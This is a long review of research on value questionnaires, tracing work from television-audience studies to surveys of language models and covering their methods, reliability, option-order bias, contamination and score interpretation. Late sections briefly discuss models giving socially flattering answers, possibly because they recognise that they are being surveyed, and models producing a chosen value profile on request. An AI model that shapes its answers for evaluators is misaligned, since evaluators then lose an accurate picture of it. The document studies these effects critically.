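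Uhls suggested that new communication technology caused the rise of fame as a value between 1997 and 2007. According to UCLA Health, she attributes its later fall partly to the further growth of social media, which made popularity seem easier to attain and fame less special. The same cause can have opposite effects at different times, but six sampled years are too few to test this explanation.

The sample is more useful as a starting point for asking what many children saw in those years, because the most popular programmes reach the most children. Uhls acknowledged that finding out whether those children came to value fame would require studying the audience.

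### Do viewers absorb values or choose programmes that share them?

Interviewers for *A Correlation Study of the Relationship Between Human Values and Broadcast Television* (Thornton, 1976) asked 200 people in the Lansing area to rank Rokeach's 18 terminal values by personal importance. The respondents later ranked the same values by how strongly they thought television promoted them. Thornton then computed the Spearman correlation between each person's two rankings.

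The respondents largely agreed that television gave most importance to pleasure, an exciting life, a comfortable life and social recognition, which ranked 14th, 15th, 13th and 18th among their own values. Across the whole sample, the composite ranking of television's values correlated at −0.23 with the composite ranking of the respondents' own. The match was closer among people who watched more than 19 hours a week, whose median correlation was 0.03, compared with −0.12 for lighter viewers. This difference was statistically significant, but heavy viewers' own values still typically had almost no relation to those they saw on television.

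Cultivation, in which viewers gradually absorb television's values, would explain the difference. Reverse causation would also explain it, because people who already care about comfort and excitement may like what they see on television and watch more. This is selective exposure, the tendency to choose messages that agree with one's existing beliefs and values. In media system dependency theory, too, people's goals influence what they watch. Thornton included both directions in his theory and said that his study was not designed primarily to test which was right.

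Education is a third possible explanation. Less educated respondents watched more television, and their rankings of their own values were also closer to the rankings they attributed to television. Thornton compared heavy with light viewers without holding education constant, so the difference may come from schooling. The respondents also supplied both rankings themselves. Someone who enjoys television may credit it with her own values, which would raise the correlation even if the programmes had neither changed her values nor attracted her.

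Thornton also tested whether people with similar values prefer similar programmes, as selective exposure implies. He had everyone rank 18 programmes and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.295 among nine people with similar terminal values and 0.219 in the whole sample. Because *W* tends to be higher in small groups, the average correlation between two people's rankings is a better comparison. It equals (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of people, which gives about 0.21 for the nine and 0.22 for all 200. People with similar terminal values therefore agreed no more than the whole sample did. Among 16 people with similar instrumental values the average was 0.42, so the evidence for selective exposure is mixed. The rankings were also stated preferences, which may differ from what people watched.

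Repeated interviews can help to separate the two directions of influence. Gerbner and colleagues followed 349 New Jersey schoolchildren. After controlling for IQ, social class and earlier answers, they found that children who watched more television in one year were more fearful and mistrustful the next. They reported in a footnote that fear and mistrust also seemed to influence later viewing. As they rightly pointed out, both can be true, and a comparison at a single time would then mix the two effects. However, they measured fear and mistrust rather than values, and Thornton, who did measure values, interviewed each person only once.

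## Giving a value questionnaire to a language model

A researcher can give a language model the same questionnaire hundreds of times in an afternoon, and each new session starts with no record of the last. But the standard instructions were written for human respondents, so the researcher has to make several decisions that a survey of people never requires. Each of these decisions can change the scores.

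One item from the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, can show how to give a value questionnaire to a language model: "It is important to him to take care of people he is close to." This is one of the three items on caring, and respondents rate it from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The ratings in the next three subsections are invented examples.

### Choosing and wording the questions

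The researcher first chooses an inventory. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on models, finds that Schwartz's theory is the most widely used theory of values in this research, often through the SVS or the PVQ. The PVQ-RR gives caring its own score, but the 21-item European form has only two items for all of benevolence, one about helping people and one about loyalty to friends. A model that rated the first 6 and the second 4 would score 5 for benevolence, which would hide the difference between the two ratings.

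Another problem is that a model has no family or friends to be close to, and items about pleasure or personal safety assume the respondent has a body. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, kept the items and added only an instruction to answer without elaborating. This keeps the results comparable with human data but doesn't specify who "you" is in "like you". The model's answer could describe a computer program, a typical person or the polite assistant that its developer trained it to imitate.

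In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) instead told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected the style the creators wanted. A score of 6 for caring is then the model's rating of how well caring fits the developer's intentions, which it could have learned from articles about the company.

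A researcher could also rewrite the item, replacing "people he is close to" with "people who use it". The new wording suits a chatbot better, but it changes the subject from family and friends to customer service, so human scores on the original item are no longer a fair comparison.

### Sessions and personas

A model computes each token from everything already in the session. If all 57 items appear together, its rating of a later item can depend on the ratings it has already given, and a run of sixes may lead to another six. Asking each item in a fresh session prevents this, but the answers then no longer resemble those of a single respondent, because they share only the model and the prompt. Rozen and colleagues wanted to know whether the answers within one session fit together, so they presented all 57 items at once, though they also tried presenting them serially to some of the models.

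The researcher can add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person. Suppose the model rates caring 5 with no persona, 6 as a retired nurse and 4 as a young bond trader. The last two ratings reflect what the model has learned about how people describe nurses and traders. The first shows how the model answers by default, though it also depends on the wording of the instructions.

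### From answers to scores

Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45. Its average rating over many runs will be about 5.45, while at a temperature of zero it will normally be 5. Researchers can calculate the 5.45 from the two probabilities without repeated runs, but companies that sell access to their models over the internet rarely supply the probabilities, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in models. Most researchers who study commercial models therefore have to estimate the average from repeated runs.

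*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* compares three ways of reading a model's answer: the probability of the option's label, the text the model generates, and the perplexity of the whole answer, which measures how improbable its wording is under the model. All three gave noticeably different results when the format changed but the meaning did not. Perplexity was the most robust overall.

Some models decline to rate themselves and answer that an AI has no personal values. Suppose a model rates caring 6 in three sessions and refuses in two. Its average is 6 if the researcher drops the refusals, 5 if each counts as the midpoint of the scale (3.5), and 4 if each counts as "not like me at all" (1). Requiring a bare number avoids the problem but forces a rating from a model that would otherwise have declined. Didenko and colleagues warn against interpreting refusals as values, because refusals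 partly reflect safety policies and regulations that differ between countries.

The researcher then centres the scores, as with human respondents. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares American and Chinese models using other questionnaires, also divides the centred scores by the standard deviation of each respondent's ratings. Suppose two models have centred scores for caring of 0.5 and 1.5, and the standard deviations of their ratings are also 0.5 and 1.5. Both models would then score 1. Removing this difference makes sense if one model simply uses more of the scale, but not if it separates important from unimportant values more sharply.

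A score is high or low only relative to a comparison group. Rozen et al. and Hadar-Shoval et al. both used published PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups as the comparison. Compared with these people, a model that ranks caring first gives an ordinary answer. However, a model could match the average over all 49 groups without resembling the people of any one country.

### The first studies

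Researchers began with small tests. In 2022, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg examined how temperature affected GPT-3's answers to the Human Values Scale, the 21-item European form.

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR ten times to each of Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four models gave more weight to universalism and self-direction than the human sample did, and less to achievement, power and security. Their profiles also differed enough for a statistical procedure to distinguish them.

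The researchers reported good reliability and validity, based partly on a factor analysis. But they had only 40 completed questionnaires from four models. Ten sessions with GPT-4 are closer to one person answering ten times than to ten people, so the study had far fewer independent respondents than the theory has values.

### When do the answers form a circle?

Rozen and colleagues asked whether a set of sessions with one model would resemble a human population. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each model completed the PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Half the sessions used the male form of the questionnaire and half the female form. The prompts were

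- basic: the questionnaire's instructions with no persona,
- value anchor: "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one of the 19 values, such as "obeying all rules and laws",
- demographic: a random age, gender, occupation and hobby,
- generated persona: a description of two or three sentences that the model had written itself,
- name: a title and a surname from one of five ethnic groups.

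The easier test compared a model's average ranking of the values with the human ranking. The Spearman correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. With the value anchor, GPT-4 ranked caring for close others near the top and dominance over people last.

The correlations between values were a harder test. For each set of 300 sessions, the researchers computed how the 19 scores correlated and turned the correlations into a map by multidimensional scaling, as Schwartz does for people. Since a map can come out rotated or shifted without any change in its shape, they first aligned it with the human map (a step called Procrustes analysis). They then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A total of 0 means the maps coincide. These are the totals at a temperature of 0.7:

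| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

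The value anchor fitted best or tied for best in every model except the larger Gemma, where the demographic prompt did very slightly better. The basic prompt fitted poorly in every model, producing either almost identical answers in every session or inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that a model cannot be treated as an individual with coherent priorities, but that with suitable prompts it can produce a population of such individuals.

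The researchers also worked out why anchoring succeeds. When they told a model to answer as someone who holds one value, it also gave high ratings to that value's neighbours on the circle and low ratings to the values opposite. In five of the six models, the ratings followed a smooth wave around the circle. Suppose a value at angle θ gets the score cos(θ − φ) when the anchor is at angle φ. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across sessions between two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ works out as

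*r* = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

When 19 values are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, values at right angles do not correlate, and opposites correlate at close to −1. Scaling a table of these correlations produces a perfect circle.

So the researchers create the differences between "respondents", and the model's other ratings reflect what it has learned about which values go together. This is a real finding, because nobody told the models how to rate the other 18 values. But they learned the pattern from human writing, which includes a large literature on Schwartz's theory. The result doesn't show that the models hold the values, since an actor who knows what people with each value are like could pass the same test in 19 roles without sharing any of them.

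The basic prompt's failure to reproduce Schwartz's circle is also weaker evidence against the model having coherent priorities than it looks, because the circle comes from differences between people. If one woman completed the questionnaire 300 times, her answers would vary through inattention and changes of mood, and there is little reason to expect that variation to produce the circle. Sessions with an unchanging prompt are more like her 300 attempts than like a survey of different people. Inconsistent answers about the same value are a better reason to doubt that the model has coherent priorities.

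### Thirty models and the full SVS

In *Do AI Models Have Values?*, Zhang and Han (2026) used the older questionnaire, the SVS, to compare models. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary, they gave all 57 items to 30 models from ten developers. The models had to answer with a number on the nine-point scale, in repeated trials, and six also answered in Chinese. The study collected more than 50,000 ratings. If the trials were spread evenly, that is roughly 25 ratings of each item for each model and language.

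The SVS requires more of a model than the PVQ because its items are about guiding principles in the respondent's own life and include no portrait for comparison. Averaging 25 answers reduces the effect of random sampling, but it doesn't show how a model interprets the phrase "my life".

Zhang and Han also compared the ratings with a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait or a way of answering. The vector correlated at 0.67 with contrasts between SVS scores, so the ratings have some counterpart in that activity. The two measures share only about 45% of their variation (0.67²), though, and both may reflect the role the model is playing as it answers.

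### Which values come out high and low

When models complete Schwartz's questionnaires, the order of their values is fairly predictable. *STONIC* (2026), a study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, includes PVQ-40 profiles for 14 model configurations. The average centred scores were

| Value | Score | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.84 | Stimulation | −0.15 |
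| Universalism | +0.81 | Achievement | −0.37 |
| Benevolence | +0.70 | Tradition | −0.64 |
| Hedonism | +0.25 | Conformity | −0.64 |
| Security | −0.11 | Power | −1.64 |

The top three values are the same ones that Schwartz and Bardi found at the top in most countries, and power is near the bottom in both rankings. The main difference is conformity, which ranks ninth here but is not among the three lowest values in their human data. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave the same 40-item questionnaire to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and all three also scored high on self-transcendence.

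This order has at least two plausible causes. Models learn from human writing, in which kindness has a better reputation than a hunger for power. Developers then fine-tune them to be helpful and tolerant, and to avoid trying to control people. The low scores for conformity are harder to explain this way, since developers also train models to follow instructions. Perhaps people admire the person in a conformity item, who always obeys rules, less than they admire a helpful assistant.

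### Developers and languages

Segerer found one difference between the three models: DeepSeek gave less weight to self-enhancement than ChatGPT and Gemini did. He had expected this from the contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures. But one Chinese model cannot represent Chinese models in general, and DeepSeek differs from the other two in much more than the main language of its training data. Two Chinese models also differed from each other in Value Compass, a benchmark that scores what models write instead of the ratings they give. DeepSeek-V3 showed a distinctive preference for conformity, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max emphasised universalism and benevolence.

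*Made-in China, Thinking in America* is better designed to separate nationality from the habits of a single company. It compares ten models from American companies with ten from Chinese ones. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, and in each language it answered as an American citizen, as a Chinese citizen and with no nationality. Each model repeated each of these six conditions 20 times, which makes 2,400 completed questionnaires per survey. One survey used the 19 items on ethical values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs that researchers repeat every few years, and compared the models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The paper reports that American values persist in the Chinese models.

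That result makes the developer's country a poor guide to a model's answers. Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text, and some may have trained on the output of American models. Either could explain the resemblance.

The language of the questions seems to matter more in some formats than in others. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures and found that language and model size were the main sources of difference. In an earlier study, Didenko's group put short attitude questions to models and found that changing the language moved the scores more than changing the model did. In *GYROval*, the group instead described situations with two defensible choices. Translating these into Russian moved the scores of 10 of 11 models in the same direction, but by an average of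 only 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no individual shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Didenko and colleagues attribute the contrast to the situations, which give a model more information than a bare question about attitudes does.

### Comparing 106 models with national populations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made the largest of these comparisons. They put about 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which has about 95,000 respondents. The survey does not follow Schwartz's theory, so the team had five language models assign its items to his ten values by majority vote. Every model answered in 625 scenarios, one for each combination of four circumstances (the economy, social norms, risk in the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each.

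Each person or model then has ten scores, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, and its distance from the human average is the square root of Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)², where *m*ᵢ is the average human score on value *i*. The average survey respondent was 0.527 from the centre. Some of the models were much further away:

| Model | Developer | Distance | Three leading values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | Tencent | 0.410 | hedonism, power, benevolence |
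| Doubao 1.5 | ByteDance | 0.536 | universalism, stimulation, self-direction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.608 | achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 0.764 | self-direction, stimulation, achievement |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 0.920 | stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.974 | stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1.505 | universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

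Models with similar distances again come from both countries. The paper instead contrasts the models it classes as closed-source, which were on average 87% further from the centre than the average person, with open-source models, which were 43% further. Fine-tuning did not always bring a model closer to people. It moved scores almost directly towards the human average in the Qwen family, but in a quite different direction in early Llama models.

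Having a model reason before it answered changed the average scores only a little. The largest increases were 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole distributions of answers. No two human groups in the survey were more than 0.484 apart, but most models were further than that from even the closest country. Nearly 92% of the squared gap came from a difference in averages. They conclude that models have values of their own, which cluster tightly outside the range of human diversity.

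That conclusion goes too far. National averages lie close together because averaging cancels out most of the individual differences within a country, so a single respondent can easily be further from every national average than the countries are from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 15% further from the human centre than the average respondent was. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were unusual compared with both national averages and individual respondents.

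The comparison of variation has a similar flaw. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than any national population, but a population contains thousands of people with different lives. One model answering in 625 scenarios is more like one person imagining 625 situations. Low variation would be a serious fault if the model were meant to stand in for a country's voters, but it does not show that the model is stranger than a person with firm opinions.

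The scores themselves may also be unreliable. Stimulation ranks first in the profiles of GPT-5, DeepSeek and several other models here, but sixth in the PVQ profiles in *STONIC*. The two studies tested different models, but they also measured values differently. Schwartz wrote his items to measure particular values, whereas the World Values Survey covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The shifts in stimulation that Zhang and colleagues report from a later experiment are all multiples of one eighth, which would be expected if the score rested on only a few questions. The paper's text and main table also give different leading values for two of the five groups into which the team sorted human respondents. Until researchers check the conversion against people who have completed both surveys, the distances are better evidence of differences in survey answers than of differences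 in Schwartz's ten values.

Smaller comparisons with national populations avoid that conversion but have other limits. Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec (2024) used ten survey items to place five OpenAI models on a map with 107 country points. According to Didenko and colleagues, Tao's team worded the prompt ten ways but asked each version only once, at a temperature of zero. Dokić, Pisker and Radišić (2025) compared four models with 66,018 people in 56 countries but interviewed each model only in its developer's language, so a difference between two of those models could come from the model or from the language.

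### Has a model completed the Rokeach Value Survey?

No sound study is known in which a language model ranked all 36 of Rokeach's values. Didenko and colleagues compare 14 instruments for measuring values or cultural orientation in models, but not the Rokeach Value Survey (RVS). *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also omits it, listing Schwartz's questionnaires, the World Values Survey, and two inventories of national and workplace culture as instruments for values. A study may exist outside these reviews, but the RVS is not an established instrument in research on models.

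Schwartz's questionnaires have two practical advantages over Rokeach's RVS. Researchers can check a model's answers against Schwartz's circle of values, and the RVS allows no comparable check. The PVQ-RR also has recent human data from many countries, while the best-known national rankings on the RVS are American and decades old.

Ratings also suit the way models produce answers. A researcher can present each item separately, repeat it, or read the probabilities the model assigns to the six possible answers. A ranking of 18 values has 18! possible answers, about 6.4 quadrillion, and a model may leave out a value or list one twice. The order of presentation could also influence the ranking, and alphabetical order would then favour the same values every time.

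Pairwise questions would avoid some of this. Each of Rokeach's lists contains 153 pairs of values, and a model could be asked to choose between the values in each pair, once in each order. That comes to 612 questions for the two lists, far fewer than the 150,000 that Zhang and colleagues put to each model. The answers might not form a consistent ranking, however, because the model could prefer freedom to equality, equality to wisdom and wisdom to freedom.

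## Whether a model's answers are reliable

Two models' value profiles are worth comparing only if each stays much the same after a trivial change in how the researcher obtained it. Psychologists usually check this in people by repeating the test some weeks later. Repeating the test is easy with a language model, but it misses much of the unreliability, because the answers also change when the researcher alters something that should not matter, such as the order of the options.

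### Asking the same thing again

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, at a temperature of 1. Three items happened to appear twice in the same questionnaire, so each model received them twice in identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Averages over many items were much more consistent. Thirty-five items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same response scale, and the models' averages over the two sets of 35 answers correlated at 0.915.

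A single rating from a model is quite noisy. If the noise in each answer is independent, a PVQ-RR score based on three items, each with a repeat correlation of 0.55, would have a repeat correlation of about 0.79.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The differences came from the way servers process requests in batches.

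Repeating the test more times helps only a little. Didenko and colleagues also cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well scores would hold up under other conditions the researcher could have chosen. Repeated runs average out the randomness of sampling, but they don't remove the effect of a wording that pushes the answers upwards every time.

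### Wording, option order and language

Plisiecki and colleagues tested each model with two sets of instructions that both asked for its own answers. The neutral version did not specify who was answering. The other told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its processing corresponded to the human experience in the item. The researchers scored the models under each version, giving most weight to items on which the models' own answers had differed from one another much more than their imitations of a typical person. The two resulting rankings of the models correlated at only 0.48. However, the versions differ in more than wording, because the second tells the model how to interpret "I".

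A test called PromptEval used changes closer to trivial rewording, although on an exam of factual knowledge. According to Didenko and colleagues, scores on a single subject differed by about 10% on average between the best and worst of 100 prompt templates, while the ranking of models over all subjects hardly changed. Questions about values may be more sensitive to wording, since they have no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent.

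*STONIC* tested the effect of option order more directly, by presenting pairs of responses to everyday and ethical dilemmas in both orders and measuring how far the share of choices for the first option departed from 50%. All 18 model configurations with enough usable answers showed a statistically significant preference for one position, ten for the first and eight for the second. The median departure was only 2 percentage points, but this understates the effect because departures in opposite directions cancel out. Ministral 8B chose the first option about 66% of the time and Llama 3 8B about 39%, and the departure exceeded 5 percentage points in more than half of the configurations.

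In 2024 experiments summarised by Didenko and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that the letters attached to the options biased models' choices more than the options' positions did. Changing which letter stood in which place made little difference, but removing the letters sharply reduced the bias. On 1,000 balanced questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. If the options always appear in the same order, two models can therefore seem to hold different values when they differ only in which letters they favour.

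Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models preferred the option labelled "A" when answering survey questions. After the researchers corrected for order and labels, the models' choices "trend towards uniformly random survey responses" (quoted in Didenko and colleagues). This is the most serious result for anyone who reads survey answers as opinions, because little pattern remains after the correction. However, other studies found regular value profiles, such as power ranking near the bottom across many models, so the result probably does not hold for every model and questionnaire.

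To counter a model's bias towards options in certain positions, researchers can present each question with its options in every order and average the answers. This takes only two requests per question when there are two options. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose one position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they combined all 32 versions of the prompt.

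A change of language is harder to treat as trivial, since a bilingual person may also answer differently in each language. Didenko and colleagues' Russian translation changed scores only slightly, but language can also affect how consistently a model applies a principle. When DeepSeek-R1 judged cases it had written, its verdict differed from the intended one in 1.5% of cases in Chinese and 6.9% in English. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 0.2% in Chinese and 0.5% in English.

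### Writing a case and then judging it

The DeepSeek figures come from Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, who tested whether a model applies a value principle in the same way in two roles. They started with 158 principles on subjects such as physical safety and national harmony. For each one, a model

1. wrote about 100 short cases, each consisting of a user's query and a response, some meant to comply with the principle and others meant to violate it,
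2. received the cases back in a new context, with no sign of who had written them,
3. judged whether each case complied.

The consistency score is the share of cases in which the judgement matched the intention. Across 24 models, it ranged from 99.8% for GPT-5.1 to 71.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct, both with Chinese prompts. The version of that Qwen model that reasons before answering scored 98.9%.

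Mismatches usually occur because the model failed to write the kind of case it was supposed to write, not because it contradicted its own values. Wu and colleagues asked people to examine 200 mismatches without telling them which model had produced each one. This failure accounted for 164 of the mismatches (82%). Another 30 (15%) were reversals, in which the case was as intended but the judgement was wrong. The other six involved ambiguous cases or refusals, or were unresolved.

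About 39% of Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct's cases were meant to violate a principle. Agreement was nearly 100% on the compliant cases but only about 26% on the violating ones, as calculated from that share and two published scores, one overall and one that weights both kinds of case equally. Most of its attempts to write a violation evidently turned out harmless. The model correctly judged 94% of 710 difficult cases from a separate set, whose labels three other models had agreed on. Its weakness was therefore in writing examples of violations, perhaps because developers train models not to produce them.

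The equal weighting also shows which models score well by avoiding violations. Qwen3-14B scored 93.5% overall, but only 9% of its cases were meant as violations, and its equally weighted score was 67.6%.

VALCON is therefore weak evidence about value questionnaires. It did not put the same question to the model in two roles, and judging whether a response follows a stated principle does not measure how important that principle is in the model's answers. If the audit's 15% applied to Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct, true reversals would make up about 4% of its cases, not 29%. The test matters more to developers who use one model both to generate training examples and to check them.

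### Does the model know the scoring key?

Schwartz's items and scoring instructions appear in many articles and on many websites, so they may also be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. A person who had studied the scoring key could produce any profile on request, and a model might do the same.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four inventories, including the 40-item PVQ. They separated knowledge of the items from knowledge of the scoring, and then tested whether models could use that knowledge to reach a target. These are the results for the PVQ:

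| Task | Measure | Average of 21 models | Baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number | similarity to the real item | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | share correct | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Match an item to one of ten values | accuracy score (F1) | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Convert answer options into scores | average error in points | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
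| Choose the answer that earns a given score | average error in points | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.01 |

The tasks use different kinds of baseline. For the first task, Han and colleagues measured how similar a general definition of each value is to the items that measure it. The average model came no closer to the real wording than these definitions did, so most models could not recite the PVQ, though GPT-5 did better. For the keyword task, the baseline is the models' 10th-percentile score, but the models below it may have seen the items too. For the last three tasks, the baseline is random guessing.

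Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ is strongly contaminated. Their scoring results show that models can apply the questionnaire's scoring rules, but not that they learned those rules from the questionnaire. A person who has never heard of Schwartz can match a portrait of someone who wants to be rich with "power", especially when "power" is on the list of answers. Converting PVQ options into scores is also easy, because a closer likeness always earns a higher score. On this task, Llama 3.1 405B had an average error of 2.29 points, worse than guessing, possibly because it often numbered the options backwards.

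Researchers worry about a model's ability to hit a target score, whether it comes from memory or comprehension. But every prompt in that task stated the target score, so the experiment shows that a model can produce a chosen profile when asked, not whether models do anything similar during an ordinary questionnaire. A researcher could test this by comparing answers to the published items with answers to new items on the same values that had never appeared online.

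A model's answers can be reliable even if its training data is contaminated. A model that had learned from journal articles how people usually rank Schwartz's values could reproduce that order every time. Its scores would be highly consistent, but they would measure its knowledge of psychology rather than its values, which is a failure of construct validity.

### Why a high Cronbach's alpha can mislead

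For a scale of *k* items, the general formula for Cronbach's alpha is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*V*ᵢ/*V*),

where *V*ᵢ is the variance of item *i* across respondents and *V* is the variance of their total scores. When people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. In a survey of people, a high alpha for the three caring items means that the items agree about who values caring more and who values it less.

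Some researchers calculate alpha from repeated runs of a single model and treat each run as a respondent. To see what this measures, suppose the model's rating of item *i* in run *j* is

*m*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *m*ᵢ is the model's usual rating of the item, *u*ⱼ is a shift that affects every item in that run, and *e*ᵢⱼ is random noise in one answer. The usual rating is the same in every run, so it contributes nothing to the variance and drops out. If *U* is the variance of the shared shift and *E* the variance of the noise, the formula reduces to

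α = *kU*/(*kU* + *E*).

The model's usual rating of caring does not affect this result. With three items, *U* = 0.3 and *E* = 0.1, alpha is 0.9, which most psychologists would call excellent. This shared shift could arise because earlier ratings influence later ones in the same session. If the researcher presents each item in a new session, the shared shift disappears and the expected alpha falls to about zero, although the model's average ratings may be just as steady as before. If a model gives identical answers in every run, the answers have no variance, so alpha is undefined.

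In a human sample, *u* represents the differences between people that the scale is meant to detect. Runs of a single model contain no such differences. Treating those runs as separate respondents would be pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units.

Combining several models only partly solves this, as the 40 questionnaires that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues collected from four models show. A formula from survey sampling, which Didenko and colleagues apply to models, gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

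1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.9, the factor for ten runs is 9.1, and the 40 questionnaires carry about as much information as 4.4 independent ones. Running each model 1,000 times would barely raise that number.

Persona prompts create variation between runs. If a researcher prompts one run to answer as a generous person and another as a selfish one, scores on the caring items will rise and fall together and alpha will be high. This high alpha shows only that the model interprets the three items consistently when it plays a role.

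### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues avoided pseudoreplication by comparing 50 different models. They gave each model a single score on each of 45 questionnaires, which covered personality, anxiety, empathy, religion, values and other topics, and looked for dimensions shared across the scores. The first dimension explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Thirty-two of the questionnaires had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first dimension.

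If two models score differently on empathy, mindfulness and need for certainty, all three differences could come from a single underlying dimension. Plisiecki and colleagues named it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims experiences such as feelings and bodily sensations. GPT-5.4-Pro was at one extreme and Cohere's small Command R7B at the other. Two models from the same company, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were far apart.

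To test this interpretation, the researchers had the models answer again as a typical human. A model can describe what people feel without claiming to feel it, so the models should disagree less about experience. The variance between models fell by about 61% overall, and by much more for some items. It was almost 16 times as large in the neutral condition as in the human one for "I seek out pleasure in life", from their Schwartz questionnaire, and 13 times as large for "I value my creativity and individuality".

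These two items matter for value research because they are used to measure hedonism and self-direction. One model may score lower on hedonism than another only because it is less likely to describe itself as a being that enjoys things. Centring would not fully correct for this, because it removes only a tendency to give high ratings to everything.

Social desirability bias also contributes to the dimension. Psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 289 items for how favourably agreement would present a person. Models at the Command R7B end of the dimension tended to agree more with unflattering items and less with flattering ones, and this pattern was stronger than the one for inner experience. Scores on a questionnaire designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the dimension.

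A separate question is whether models give more flattering answers because they can tell that they are taking a survey. Plisiecki and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues that reported a human-like social desirability bias in models' survey answers. The experiment by Plisiecki and colleagues cannot show that recognition is the cause, because the model was told in all three versions of the prompt that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. A direct test would give a model the same items with and without signs of a survey, for instance by placing some of them in an ordinary conversation.

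The latent-structure study has other limits. The six properties that the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension. The study also did not give the same 45 questionnaires to people. Several of the questionnaires concern distress, and people who report distress on one tend to report it on the others, so a large first dimension might appear in people as well. The study's Schwartz questionnaire had 30 items on a five-point scale, unlike the standard SVS, and reducing it to a single score loses the oppositions between values that make up the value circle. The result is a good reason to distrust differences between models on any one scale, but it does not show that their value profiles have only one dimension.

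### The interface and the scorer as part of the measurement

*STONIC* treats a value score as a product of both the model and the method used to obtain it. The method includes the interface (the kind of answer the researcher requests) and the scorer (whatever turns that answer into values). The study used 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of open-weight models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own response without seeing the options.

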